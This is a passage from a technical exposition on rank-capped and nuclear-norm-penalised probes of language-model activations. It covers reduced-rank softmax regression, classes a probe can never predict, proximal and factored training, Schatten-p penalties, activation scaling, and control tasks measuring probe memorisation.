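Statisticians call softmax regression the multinomial logit. Yee and Hastie (2003), in *Reduced-rank vector generalized linear models*, extended reduced-rank regression from continuous outcomes to many other data types. They concentrated on the multinomial version, which is the same model as the factored softmax probe, and applied it to workforce data and a classification problem. Yee traces the model to a 1984 paper by J. A. Anderson (not the T. W. Anderson who worked on reduced-rank regression), who called it the stereotype model. Anderson's rank-one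 version also required the class slopes to follow a set order, which suits ordered categories such as mild, moderate and severe. Yee's software drops that requirement because it would make estimation very difficult.

Linear discriminant analysis leads to the same kind of classifier by modelling the activations themselves. Suppose that the activations in class k are normally distributed with mean μₖ, that all classes share a covariance matrix Σ, and that class k makes up a fraction πₖ of the data. Bayes' rule then gives softmax probabilities with

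wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ

bₖ = log πₖ − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ

The centred weight matrix has rank one if the K class means all lie on a line, rank two if they lie in a plane, and so on. Reduced-rank discriminant analysis constrains the means in this way and has a closed-form solution. It keeps the r directions along which the class means vary most relative to the variation within classes, weighting each mean by the size of its class.

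*rrr for Multivariate Regression*, a guide to an R package, presents discriminant analysis as a special case of reduced-rank regression. The outputs are one-hot labels (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest), and the weighting is the inverse of their covariance, or a pseudo-inverse, since the entries of each label sum to one and this makes the covariance singular. Without this weighting, each class mean counts in proportion to the square of the class's frequency rather than the frequency itself, so a class with 1% of the examples gets a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

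Discriminant analysis is quick to compute and can initialize gradient descent. But it assumes that every class is normally distributed with the same covariance, and its estimate of that d × d covariance matrix is unreliable when examples are scarce. *An Efficient Convex Formulation for Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (Zeng, Zhang and Mai, 2023) describes a method for large numbers of inputs that looks for a sparse subspace. This method may suit activations less well, since their informative directions need not line up with a few coordinates.

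### Many classes on a line or a circle

The cap limits the number of directions a probe can use, but not the number of classes. A rank-one probe uses a single number, s = Bx, which is the activation's position along one direction. Suppose three classes have slopes 1, 2 and 3 and no biases, so their logits are s, 2s and 3s. Class 3 has the highest probability when s is positive, and class 1 does when s is negative. Class 2 never has the highest probability on its own, and its probability peaks at one third, when s = 0 and all three classes tie.

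Biases of −0.5, −2 and −4.5 give every class an interval:

| Position s | Class 1: s − 0.5 | Class 2: 2s − 2 | Class 3: 3s − 4.5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | Class 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Class 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | Class 3 |

The boundaries are at s = 1.5 and s = 2.5. Class k has bias −k²/2, so its logit equals s²/2 − (s − k)²/2. The term s²/2 is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax, so the most probable class is the one whose number is closest to s. With the same pattern of biases, each of 45 classes would have its own interval. Discriminant analysis produces the same biases, up to a shared constant, for equally common classes with means 1, 2 and 3 and a variance of one.

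A single direction can therefore be enough to fit arbitrary labels. If the training activations are linearly independent, which is possible only with no more examples than activation coordinates, some direction places every example in the middle of the correct interval.

The biases help only because the cap does not apply to them. A researcher might append a constant 1 to each activation and cap the rank of the enlarged weight matrix. At rank one, the biases would then be proportional to the slopes. That only shifts s by a constant, so class 2 could still never have the highest probability. By default, Yee's software does not apply the cap to the intercept.

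A rank-two probe can predict every class even without biases. If seven class vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, the class whose vector is closest in angle to Bx has the largest logit, so each class gets a sector of about 51 degrees. Any number of classes can fit around the circle, but adding more makes the sectors narrower and the margins smaller. In the middle of a sector, the largest logit exceeds the next largest by 38% of its own value with seven classes, but by only 1% with 45. With 45 classes, the logits would have to be almost 40 times as large to produce the same margin, and weight decay discourages the large weights this would require.

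### When a class can win

Both examples follow from a general condition. Class k can never win outright if, and only if, there are non-negative weights λⱼ on the other classes that sum to one and satisfy

Σ λⱼwⱼ = wₖ and Σ λⱼbⱼ ≥ bₖ

Such a class can never have the strictly largest logit. The same weighted average of the other classes' logits equals wₖ·x + Σ λⱼbⱼ, which is at least as large as the logit of class k, and the largest of those logits is at least as large as their average. Conversely, if no such weights exist, class k has the strictly largest logit for some x, by Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities.

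Without biases, only the first equation matters, and it means that wₖ lies in the convex hull of the other class vectors. With biases, each class corresponds to a point at position wₖ and height bₖ, and a class cannot win if its point is on or below the convex hull of the others. In the three-class example, the slope of class 2 is the average of 1 and 3, and the average of the neighbouring biases is −2.5. Class 2 wins an interval because its bias, −2, is higher than that average. The interval would disappear if its bias were −2.5 or lower. Under the discriminant-analysis formula, this happens when class 2 is at most about 61% as common as each of its neighbours, because log 0.61 is about −0.5.

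### Unreachable classes in language models

A language model's output layer is also a softmax over a limited number of directions, with one class for each word or word fragment. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the convex hull bound for words and tested it on small recurrent language models with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. They compared the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text between words that appeared to lie inside the hull and words that did not. In one 50-dimensional model, this maximum averaged 0.004% for the top 500 interior words and 44.3% for the other group. At 200 dimensions, the averages were 0.113% and 99.0%.

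Demeter and colleagues used an approximate search for interior words and tuned it to flag at least 1,000 words in each model, so the number of flagged words is poor evidence of how common the problem is. They also claim that biases do not remove the bound. The three-class example shows that this is wrong in general, but it may have been true of their models, because the average biases they measured were small.

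Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez called classes that can never come first "unargmaxable" and replaced the approximate search with an exact test. For each class, a linear programme looks for an x that satisfies

(wⱼ − wₖ)·x + bⱼ − bₖ < 0 for every other class j

Grivas and colleagues found no unreachable words in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2. The 13 models that did have them were all translation models from one collection, and nearly all the unreachable items were rare or garbled word fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more language models and also found none. With random weights and 10,000 classes, Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable classes above about 30 dimensions. A probe with five or six directions is well below that, though it also has far fewer classes.

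An output layer can have too few dimensions even if every class can be the top prediction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that models with fewer than 1,000 hidden dimensions tended to develop degenerate representations late in training, and their performance suffered. They attribute this to a mismatch between the hidden dimension and the high rank of the probabilities the model has to reproduce.

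### What else a given rank rules out

Even when a probe can predict every class, a low cap on rank limits which pairs of classes can share a boundary, where both tie for the highest logit. At rank one, the classes lie along a line, so 45 classes have only 44 boundaries, although there are 990 pairs. At rank two, the classes lie in a plane, and at most 3K − 6 pairs of K classes can share a boundary, which is 129 pairs for 45 classes. At rank three or higher, with biases, some arrangements let every pair share a boundary.

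If two classes share no boundary, the probe cannot give those two equal probability and every other class less, because a third class scores at least as high wherever their logits are equal. In the three-class example, classes 1 and 3 tie at s = 2, where class 2 has the highest logit. Similarly, a rank-one probe for parts of speech might predict a third tag for a word that could have either of two.

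The number of possible rankings shows how tight the restriction is. Grivas and colleagues list these counts for ten classes, which have 3,628,800 rankings in all:

| Rank | Rankings without biases | Rankings with biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 46 |
| 2 | 90 | 916 |
| 3 | 1,742 | 10,366 |
| 6 | 557,640 | 1,066,644 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |

The number of possible class rankings is the same for all weights in general position, but the weights determine which rankings those are. Even when few rankings are possible, training can therefore favor weights that allow the ones that occur in the data. A probe that only has to get the top class right may not need the others.

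The restriction is more severe for probes that predict several yes-or-no properties at once. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) use a formula from 1965 to count the combinations of answers that a low-rank matrix can produce. With ten properties, three directions and no biases, the formula gives 92 of the 1,024 combinations. Biases raise the count to 176. The restriction is less severe if few properties are true at once. For any number of properties, there is a matrix of rank 2k + 1 that can produce every combination in which at most k are true, but ordinary training may not find it. In a medical coding model with 8,921 labels and 50 dimensions, Grivas and colleagues found a combination in the test data that the model could not predict for any input.

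### How a rare class disappears

A capped probe may never predict a rare class, even when the cap would allow it to. Suppose activations have two informative directions, and each class has a variance of one in each direction. Two common classes, each with 49.5% of the examples, have means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The rare class has the other 1%, with its mean at (0, 5), far from both.

| Probe | Recall, common classes | Recall, rare class | Overall accuracy |
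|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, lowest cross-entropy | 98% and 98% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Rank 1, tilted direction | 90% and 80% | 90% | 85.0% |
| Rank 2 | 98% and 98% | 96% | 97.7% |

The rank-one probe with the lowest cross-entropy uses the horizontal direction, which separates the common classes. The rare class then falls between them, and its low frequency gives it a low bias, so the probe never assigns it a probability above about 7%. Adding the second direction raises the rare class's recall (the share of its examples that the probe labels correctly) from 0% to 96%, but raises overall accuracy by only one percentage point. With the five-point tolerance that Hernandez and Andreas used, rank one would be sufficient here.

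The tilted probe distinguishes all three classes along one direction, with their means at about −1.3, 1.3 and 3.8 and boundaries halfway between neighbouring means. Training on the natural class frequencies does not produce this direction, because the two common classes are harder to tell apart along it. Giving the rare class more weight in the loss would favour such a direction but would considerably reduce overall accuracy.

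Demeter and colleagues found a similar gap between performance on rare words and overall performance in a language model with 100 dimensions. They mixed in predictions from a three-word frequency model when an interior word was likely. Test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 645.6 to 306.7 on interior words, but only from 67.4 to 67.0 overall.

Published results for capped probes generally do not show whether a probe misses some classes entirely. Hewitt and Liang report 97.0% accuracy for 45 part-of-speech tags at rank 10, compared with 97.2% at the default setting. In Hernandez and Andreas's supplementary tests, a linear softmax probe with five directions reached 94% on ELMo's first layer, compared with 97% for the full activation. Rare tags, such as those for interjections and foreign words, make up so little of the text that a probe could miss every instance of several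 of them and lose no more than three points of accuracy.

Reporting recall for each class at each rank would reveal such losses. If a class has zero recall, the linear programme can show whether the probe could ever predict it. The test takes little compute because the r numbers in Bx can replace x. Testing all 45 classes at rank six requires 45 problems, each with 44 inequalities and six unknowns. The search should cover only the range of values that real activations produce, since biases can create bounded regions that no activation reaches.

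## The nuclear-norm penalty

A researcher who doesn't want to fix the rank in advance can penalise the nuclear norm instead. The probe then minimises

−Σ log p(correct class) + λ‖W‖_*

over W and b, where ‖W‖_* is the sum of the singular values of W and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The problem is convex, and a large enough λ makes some singular values exactly zero, so the rank comes out of the fit. Powers, Hastie and Tibshirani (2017), in *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes*, proposed this as a replacement for the reduced-rank multinomial logit, which was too slow to fit on their baseball data. They leave the biases out of the penalty. Pimentel and colleagues use the same objective for probes, but mention the option of appending a constant 1 to each activation, in which case the penalty covers the biases too.

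### Why the sum of singular values stands in for rank

The rank is not convex, so a natural substitute is its convex envelope, the closest convex function below it. For matrices whose spectral norm is at most one, the convex envelope is the nuclear norm (Blomberg, Rojas and Wahlberg, 2015, *Approximate Regularization Paths for Nuclear Norm Minimization Using Singular Value Bounds*).

If no singular value of a matrix exceeds one, their sum is at most the number of non-zero ones, so the nuclear norm is at most the rank. On these matrices, a convex function that never exceeds the rank can't exceed the nuclear norm either. For example, diag(1, 0.5) is halfway between diag(1, 1) and diag(1, 0), which have ranks 2 and 1, so such a function is at most 1.5 there. The nuclear norm of diag(1, 0.5) is also 1.5. The same argument covers every matrix whose singular values are at most one, because any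 list of numbers between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of lists of zeros and ones.

Without the limit on the spectral norm, a convex function that never exceeds the rank can't be positive anywhere. Any W is a weighted average of the zero matrix and 1,000W, with a weight of 0.001 on 1,000W, so such a function is at most rank(W)/1,000 at W. Larger multiples push this bound toward zero. The nuclear norm is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the rank only among matrices of limited size. A full-rank W with small entries can have a lower nuclear norm than a rank-one W with large entries.

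### Soft-thresholding

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in a least-squares probe with an orthonormal design, which means that XᵀX = I. Let Ŵ be the unpenalised solution. The squared error then splits as before:

½‖Y − XWᵀ‖² = ½‖Y − XŴᵀ‖² + ½‖W − Ŵ‖²

Only the last term depends on W, so the problem is to minimise ½‖W − Ŵ‖² + λ‖W‖_*. For any given set of singular values of W, the distance to Ŵ is smallest when W has the same singular vectors as Ŵ, by von Neumann's trace inequality. Choosing those vectors does not change the penalty. What remains is a separate problem for each singular value σ of Ŵ, which is to find the s ≥ 0 that minimises

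½(s − σ)² + λs

The derivative is s − σ + λ, so the answer is s = σ − λ, or zero if σ is smaller than λ. This operation is called soft-thresholding. If the unpenalised singular values are 5, 2 and 0.5, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Singular values of W |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 5, 2, 0.5 |
| Rank cap of 2 | 5, 2, 0 |
| Nuclear norm, λ = 1 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Weight decay, ½λ‖W‖² with λ = 1 | 2.5, 1, 0.25 |

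Weight decay halves every singular value and removes none of them. The rank cap and the nuclear norm both remove the third, but the nuclear norm also takes 1 off each of the others. (Without the factor of ½ on the squared error, it would take off λ/2.)

### Shrinkage and refitting

The penalty biases the estimate by subtracting the same amount from each surviving singular value. In the table, the strongest direction loses a fifth of its size and the second loses half. A weak but real direction can lose most of its effect on the predictions.

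This bias makes it hard to choose one λ that both predicts well and recovers the rank. Suppose the true singular values are 5, 2 and 0, and the 0.5 in the estimate is noise. Removing the third direction requires a λ of at least 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the first two singular values shrink to 4.5 and 1.5, and the squared error is 0.5. The squared error is smallest, at 0.17, when λ = 1/6, but the third singular value is then still 0.33. Powers and colleagues recommend choosing λ by cross-validation, which is sensible for prediction but in this example would tend to keep one direction too many.

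The usual remedy is to use the penalised probe only to select the directions, then refit the weights on them without the nuclear-norm penalty. With an orthonormal design, refitting after a penalised fit at λ = 0.5 gives back 5, 2 and 0, the same as the rank cap. For a softmax probe, the rows of B are the right singular vectors of W with non-zero singular values, and the second fit is an ordinary softmax regression on the r numbers in Bx. The result may not be the best probe of rank r, because the penalty influenced the choice of subspace. The second fit should keep some weight decay, because the weights would otherwise grow without limit if the r numbers separate the classes perfectly.

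### Proximal gradient descent

For the softmax loss there is no formula for W. Ordinary gradient descent is also a poor fit for the problem, because the nuclear norm has no gradient where a singular value is zero, and those are the solutions we want. Powers and colleagues use proximal gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies the penalty by soft-thresholding:

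1. Compute the predicted probabilities pᵢ and the gradient G = Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ, where yᵢ is the one-hot label of example i.
2. Update the biases: b ← b − sΣ(pᵢ − yᵢ), where s is the step size.
3. Form W − sG and compute its singular value decomposition.
4. Subtract sλ from each singular value, set any negative results to zero, and multiply the pieces back together to get the new W.

If W − sG has singular values 5, 2 and 0.5, with s = 0.1 and λ = 10, the new W has singular values 4, 1 and 0. A run that starts from W = 0 keeps the mean of W's rows at zero throughout, because the columns of G sum to zero and thresholding preserves this. The solution therefore uses no rank on the direction that softmax ignores.

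Powers and colleagues prove convergence for step sizes below 1/(√K‖X‖²), where ‖X‖² is the sum of all squared activation entries. This bound is extremely small for probes. Because no eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ exceeds one half, steps up to 2/τ² are also safe, where τ is the largest singular value of X with a column of ones appended for the bias. This limit is usually far larger. In practice, they start at 0.1 and halve the step whenever it would increase the objective. They strongly recommend adding momentum, which means taking the gradient at a point slightly beyond the current W in the direction of the last change. Their R package, npmr, does this.

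Li, Zhu and Tang (2017), in *Geometry of Factored Nuclear Norm Regularization*, describe the repeated decompositions as the main obstacle for large matrices. The decompositions matter less for most probes. Computing the gradient takes on the order of nKd operations and the decomposition K²d, so with K = 45 classes and n = 10,000 examples, the decomposition adds little to each full pass through the data.

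*Tactics for Improving Least Squares Estimation* (2025) smooths the nuclear norm and reports fits about 25 times faster than npmr in one simulation and over 10 times faster in another. But it ran npmr with the default initial step size, a choice the paper notes can strongly affect speed. Smoothing also removes the penalty's kink at zero, so the solution generally has small singular values where the original penalty would give exact zeros.

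Powers and colleagues used a nuclear-norm penalty to predict which of nine outcomes would follow when a given baseball batter faced a given pitcher, training on about 9,000 such encounters. The batters' coefficient matrix had singular values of 3.66, 2.20 and 1.23, and the other six were exactly zero. The model's predictions were slightly better than those of a model trained with weight decay, but the difference was not statistically significant.

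Their simulations used 12 inputs, eight classes and 600 to 2,000 training examples. The nuclear norm gave lower test error than weight decay when the true coefficient matrix had rank two, especially with few examples, and slightly higher error when it had full rank. Pimentel and colleagues argue that any regularisation should reduce a probe's test accuracy, because their probes have few inputs relative to the size of their training sets. That argument is weaker for a probe on 4,096 activation coordinates with a few thousand labelled examples.

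### The penalty at which W becomes zero

How large does λ have to be before the probe uses no directions at all? Li and colleagues give the general optimality condition. Let W = PΣQᵀ be the decomposition of the solution with its zero singular values left out, and let G be the gradient of the loss there. Then

GQ = −λP, GᵀP = −λQ, and ‖G‖ ≤ λ

where ‖G‖ is the spectral norm. Along the directions that the probe uses, the gradient has a strength of exactly λ, and along all others its strength is at most λ. If W is zero, only the inequality is left. So the solution is W = 0 whenever λ is at least the spectral norm of the gradient at W = 0, with the biases already fitted.

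For a softmax probe, this threshold needs no training. With W = 0, the fitted biases make the predicted probabilities equal to the class frequencies, and row k of the gradient is

nₖ(μ − μₖ)

where nₖ is the number of examples in class k, μₖ is their mean activation and μ is the mean of all activations. The largest singular value of this matrix is the threshold, and the corresponding activation direction is the first to enter as λ falls below it. Each class mean counts in proportion to the square of the class's frequency, as it does in least-squares regression on one-hot labels.

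Directions that identify rare classes therefore enter the probe late. In the earlier example, two common classes have means at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and a rare class, with 1% of the data, has its mean at (0, 5). With 1,000 examples and no sampling noise, the threshold is about 1,400, and the horizontal direction enters first. The vertical direction, which identifies the rare class, enters only when λ falls to about 60, or 4% of the threshold. A researcher who stops at a larger penalty because overall accuracy looks good will have a probe that lacks this direction.

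Researchers usually want solutions for many values of λ. They can begin just below the threshold, lower λ in steps, and start each fit from the previous solution. These warm starts save time because neighbouring solutions are usually similar. A fixed list of penalties is less reliable because the threshold depends on the data. It doubles if every activation doubles, and it grows with the number of examples if the loss is a sum. A range such as the 2⁻¹⁰ to 8 used by Pimentel and colleagues can therefore cover quite different parts of the regularization path on different data.

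Blomberg and colleagues choose the grid points by a rule that guarantees a maximum error between them. They minimise a nuclear norm subject to a limit on squared error, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to softmax probes. On five engineering benchmarks, three to seven grid points kept the error in the nuclear norm within 20–30% of its maximum. Bounding the error in the singular values took three to twelve points, but the tolerances are not directly comparable.

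### Why a reported rank can depend on a cutoff

It is simpler to add λ‖W‖_* to the loss and let a deep-learning library compute the gradients, but this gives small singular values instead of zeros. The penalty pulls every non-zero singular value down with the same force, however small, so a fixed step eventually overshoots zero.

The problem appears even with a single number. The function ½(s − 0.5)² + |s| is smallest at s = 0. Starting from 0.02 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to −0.032, then to 0.121, and keeps jumping around zero. The proximal method goes from 0.02 to exactly zero and stays there. Reducing the step size makes gradient descent's jumps smaller but does not produce an exact zero.

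Suppose such a run ends with singular values of 4, 1, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.003. The rank is five with no cutoff, four with a cutoff of 0.01, three with 0.05 and two with 0.1. A reported rank therefore means little without the cutoff, and ideally a paper would also give the singular values. Another option is to finish the run with proximal steps until the small values are exactly zero.

In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) avoid the cutoff by reporting the nuclear norm itself as the measure of a linear probe's complexity. Their toolkit, Probe-Ably, also adds the penalty to the training loss. They chose the norm over the rank because the rank cannot exceed the number of classes, while the norm can take a wider range of values. But unlike the rank, the norm depends on the scale of the activations.

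### Weight decay on two factors

A factored probe offers a way to penalise the nuclear norm without any singular value decomposition. If W = AB, then ordinary weight decay on both factors is a nuclear-norm penalty in disguise:

‖W‖_* = min ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) over all A and B with AB = W

Here ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² are sums of squared entries, and the factors must be wide enough to produce W, so r has to be at least the rank of W. To prove the identity, write W as the sum of r pieces aᵢbᵢ, where aᵢ is a column of A and bᵢ is the matching row of B. Each piece has a single non-zero singular value, ‖aᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖. The nuclear norm of a sum is at most the sum of the nuclear norms, and the product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so

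‖W‖_* ≤ Σ‖aᵢ‖‖bᵢ‖ ≤ ½Σ(‖aᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖²)

No factorisation can therefore have a penalty below the nuclear norm. The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ gives a factorisation that reaches this bound, with A = UΣ^(1/2) and B = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ. For example, a singular value of 4 becomes a column of A and a row of B, each of length 2, with a penalty of ½(2² + 2²) = 4. Lengths of 1 and 4 would produce the same W with a penalty of ½(1² + 4²) = 8.5.

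The training objective for A and B with the penalty (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) therefore has the same minimum as the convex problem, as long as r is at least the rank of a solution. For a softmax probe with free biases, r = K − 1 is always large enough. If r is smaller than the rank of every solution, the cap and the penalty both constrain the probe. A rank-capped probe trained with weight decay therefore also has a nuclear-norm penalty, and it may use fewer directions than its cap allows.

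The decay has to apply to both factors. With separate strengths α for A and β for B, the same proof gives a penalty of √(αβ)‖W‖_*. If β is zero, the penalty vanishes because A can shrink while B grows to compensate. The identity also holds only when the decay is a penalty in the loss. Some versions of Adam instead shrink the weights in a separate step, which is not equivalent to adding this penalty to the loss.

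The factored objective is smooth, so unwanted directions shrink gradually toward zero instead of jumping around it. In the one-number example, with s = ab and a = b, each step multiplies both factors by about 0.95 once they are small. After 100 steps, their product has shrunk by a factor of about 30,000. The unwanted singular values are still not exactly zero, but there is usually a wide gap between them and the rest, where the cutoff can be placed.

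Weight decay on an unfactored W instead penalises the squared Frobenius norm. As noted earlier, Pimentel and colleagues mistake this for the squared nuclear norm when they derive a Gaussian prior for their probe. For singular values of 3 and 4, the squared nuclear norm is 49 and the squared Frobenius norm is 25.

The Gaussian prior gives the same density to a rank-two matrix with singular values 3 and 4 and to a rank-one matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 5. The prior that corresponds to the nuclear-norm training objective is proportional to exp(−λ‖W‖_*), so it gives a higher density to the rank-one matrix, whose nuclear norm is 5 instead of 7. A description length based on the Gaussian prior would therefore measure complexity according to a different penalty from the one used in training.

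### Local minima of the factored problem

The factored problem is no longer convex, so training could in principle stop at a poor solution. Fortunately, one calculation can show whether it has found the best one. When training has converged,

GBᵀ = −λA and AᵀG = −λB

and Li and colleagues show that these equations already imply the optimality condition for the directions in use. All that remains is to compute the gradient G at W = AB and check that its spectral norm is at most λ. If it is, W solves the original convex problem. If it is larger, the leading singular vectors u and v of G show how to improve the fit. Adding a column −√t·u to A and a row √t·vᵀ to B, for a small t, lowers the loss by about t‖G‖ and raises the penalty by only tλ.

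The same idea rules out non-global local minima when the factors are wide enough. If some column of A and the matching row of B are both zero, the improvement can use that spare pair, so a point where ‖G‖ exceeds λ cannot be a local minimum. Every local minimum with a spare pair is therefore global, a result Li and colleagues credit to earlier work.

For a softmax probe, a width of K is enough to guarantee a spare pair. The entries in each column of A sum to zero because those in each column of G do, so A has rank at most K − 1. Some nontrivial combination of its K columns is therefore zero. The two convergence equations give AᵀA = BBᵀ, so the same combination of the rows of B is also zero. Rotating the factors turns this combination into a spare pair without changing W or the penalty. At width K, every local minimum is therefore global for any λ above zero, regardless of the data.

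Narrower factors need stronger assumptions. Li and colleagues prove that if r is at least the rank of the solution, and the curvature of the loss varies by a factor of at most 1.5 across low-rank directions, then every point with zero gradient is either the global solution or a saddle point with a downhill direction. A least-squares probe on whitened activations meets the curvature condition with a factor of 1, but a softmax probe never meets it, because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. A researcher who trains a narrow softmax probe should rely on the gradient check instead.

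### Schatten-p penalties

The nuclear-norm penalty cannot remove weak directions without also shrinking strong ones. A Schatten-p penalty with p below one reduces this shrinkage by penalising Σσᵢᵖ. This sum equals the nuclear norm at p = 1 and approaches the rank as p approaches zero.

With an orthonormal design, p = ½ and λ = 1, the singular values 5, 2 and 0.5 become 4.77, 1.61 and 0, compared with 4, 1 and 0 under the nuclear norm. The larger values shrink less, but as an unpenalised singular value falls past 1.5, the penalised value drops from 1 to 0. A small change in the data can therefore add or remove a direction.

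The penalty is also not convex. The slope of σᵖ grows without bound as σ approaches zero, so W = 0 is a local minimum for every λ above zero. A run that starts too close to zero can stay there, and a direction whose singular value has reached zero may not come back. Starting from the nuclear-norm solution is one sensible approach.

Giampouras, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2020), in *A novel variational form of the Schatten-p quasi-norm*, extend the factor identity to these penalties. For any p above zero and up to one,

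Σσᵢᵖ = min Σ‖aᵢ‖ᵖ‖bᵢ‖ᵖ = min 2⁻ᵖ Σ(‖aᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖²)ᵖ

where both minima are again over factorisations W = AB. At p = 1, the last expression is weight decay on both factors. The proof also follows the earlier one, except that it replaces the triangle inequality with a result from the 1970s. This says that Σσᵢᵖ for a sum of matrices is at most the total for the separate matrices.

Each column of A is paired with the matching row of B, and the penalty tends to remove both together. After training, the number of remaining pairs is the rank. The pairs also line up with the singular directions, which ordinary weight decay does not require. For example, if W has singular values 4 and 1, factors that follow the singular directions have a penalty of 5 at p = 1 and 3 at p = ½. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees leaves the penalty at 5 for p = 1 but raises it to 3.16 for p = ½.

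*Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms* (Shang, Liu and Cheng, 2016) instead penalises a norm of each whole factor. If the factors have Schatten exponents p₁ and p₂, the exponent for W satisfies 1/p = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂. Squared Frobenius norms (exponent 2) on both factors therefore give the nuclear norm (p = 1), and nuclear norms on both give p = ½. But computing a nuclear norm for each factor again requires singular value decompositions, which the paired form avoids.

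Giampouras and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a local minimum of the paired form is also a local minimum of the original problem. Factoring then adds no new local minima, but those of the original problem remain. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on language models with a joint penalty on matching columns, varied p from 0.1 to 0.9, and used the effective rank of the trained W to decide how many directions to keep.

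### The scale of the activations

Rescaling an activation coordinate changes the singular values of the W that gives the same predictions, but not its rank. All these penalties can therefore select different directions depending on how the researcher scaled the activations.

The earlier regression example shows how much this can matter. It has three uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1, 100 and 1000, and the outputs are x₁, 0.5x₂ and 0.1x₃. If the loss is half the mean squared error, each coordinate enters the probe when λ falls below the following value:

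| Activations | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | First to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 | 50 | 100 | x₃ |
| Each coordinate divided by its standard deviation | 1 | 5 | 3.16 | x₂ |

In the original units, these are the singular values of the cross-covariance, so the path begins with the same direction as partial least squares. After rescaling, it begins with the direction that reduced-rank regression chooses, which explains the most output variance. The directions differ because the penalty applies only to the weights, and a coordinate with a large variance needs only a small weight to affect the predictions.

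Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but not the effect of correlations. If 100 coordinates carry nearly the same signal, the probe can spread a small weight over all of them, and the direction they share is still cheap. Whitening removes this advantage too. It replaces each centred activation x with S^(−1/2)x, where S is the covariance matrix, so that every direction has a variance of one. In terms of the original weights, the penalty becomes

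λ‖WS^(1/2)‖_*

The penalty is λ/√n times the nuclear norm of the n × K matrix of centred logits. It applies to the predictions instead of the weights, so any invertible linear map of the activations leaves the solution's predictions unchanged.

Whitening can amplify noise. It multiplies a direction with a variance of 0.0001 by 100, and if that direction contains mostly noise, the noise becomes as prominent as any signal. The estimated covariance also has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates. A common compromise is to use (S + εI)^(−1/2), which leaves low-variance directions smaller than the rest, but the result depends on ε and on the original units. Either way, the scaling should come from the training data only, so that no information leaks from the test set.

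A probe trained on whitened activations can be converted back to the original ones by multiplying its weight matrix by S^(−1/2) on the right and adjusting the bias for the centring. The conversion changes the singular values and the angles between directions, so anyone who reports singular values should say which version of the activations they refer to.

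## Rank and nuclear norm as limits on memorisation

A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about a network if the probe could have memorised each word's label. Hewitt and Liang argue that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A rank cap and a nuclear-norm penalty both make a probe less flexible, so either might reduce the problem.

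### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation with control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags drawn more often, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

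An ordinary held-out test does not detect this kind of memorisation, because most words in the test text also occur in the training text. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that occur in training, plus whatever the probe gets right by chance on the rest.

Their second task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

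### The rank cap on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their probes in 2019 on the first layer of ELMo, with these results for part-of-speech tagging:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout of 0.4 | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
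| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Capping the rank at 10 barely reduced performance on the real task and lowered control accuracy by 7.2 points, a modest drop given that the cap removes about three quarters of the free parameters in W. The capped probe still gets 64% of arbitrary labels right, partly because accuracy counts every occurrence of a word, and about a hundred word types make up roughly half of running English text.

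The number of weights does not determine how much a probe memorises. The rank-10 linear probe and the 10-unit network have the same number of weights, apart from biases, but the network's control accuracy is 16.6 points higher.

For dependency edges, the linear probe is bilinear. It scores a pair of words as xᵢᵀWxⱼ, where W is a d × d matrix, so a rank cap can bind at much higher values. Hewitt and Liang tried ranks of 5, 10, 50 and 100, but show the results for individual ranks only in a plot. The setting they chose was weight decay with no rank cap, which raised accuracy from 89.0% to 91.0% and selectivity from 6.6 to 7.9. Dropout gave a selectivity of 16.7 with an accuracy of 90.4%. (Their text attributes the 16.7 to the default bilinear probe, but their table shows that it belongs to the one with dropout.)

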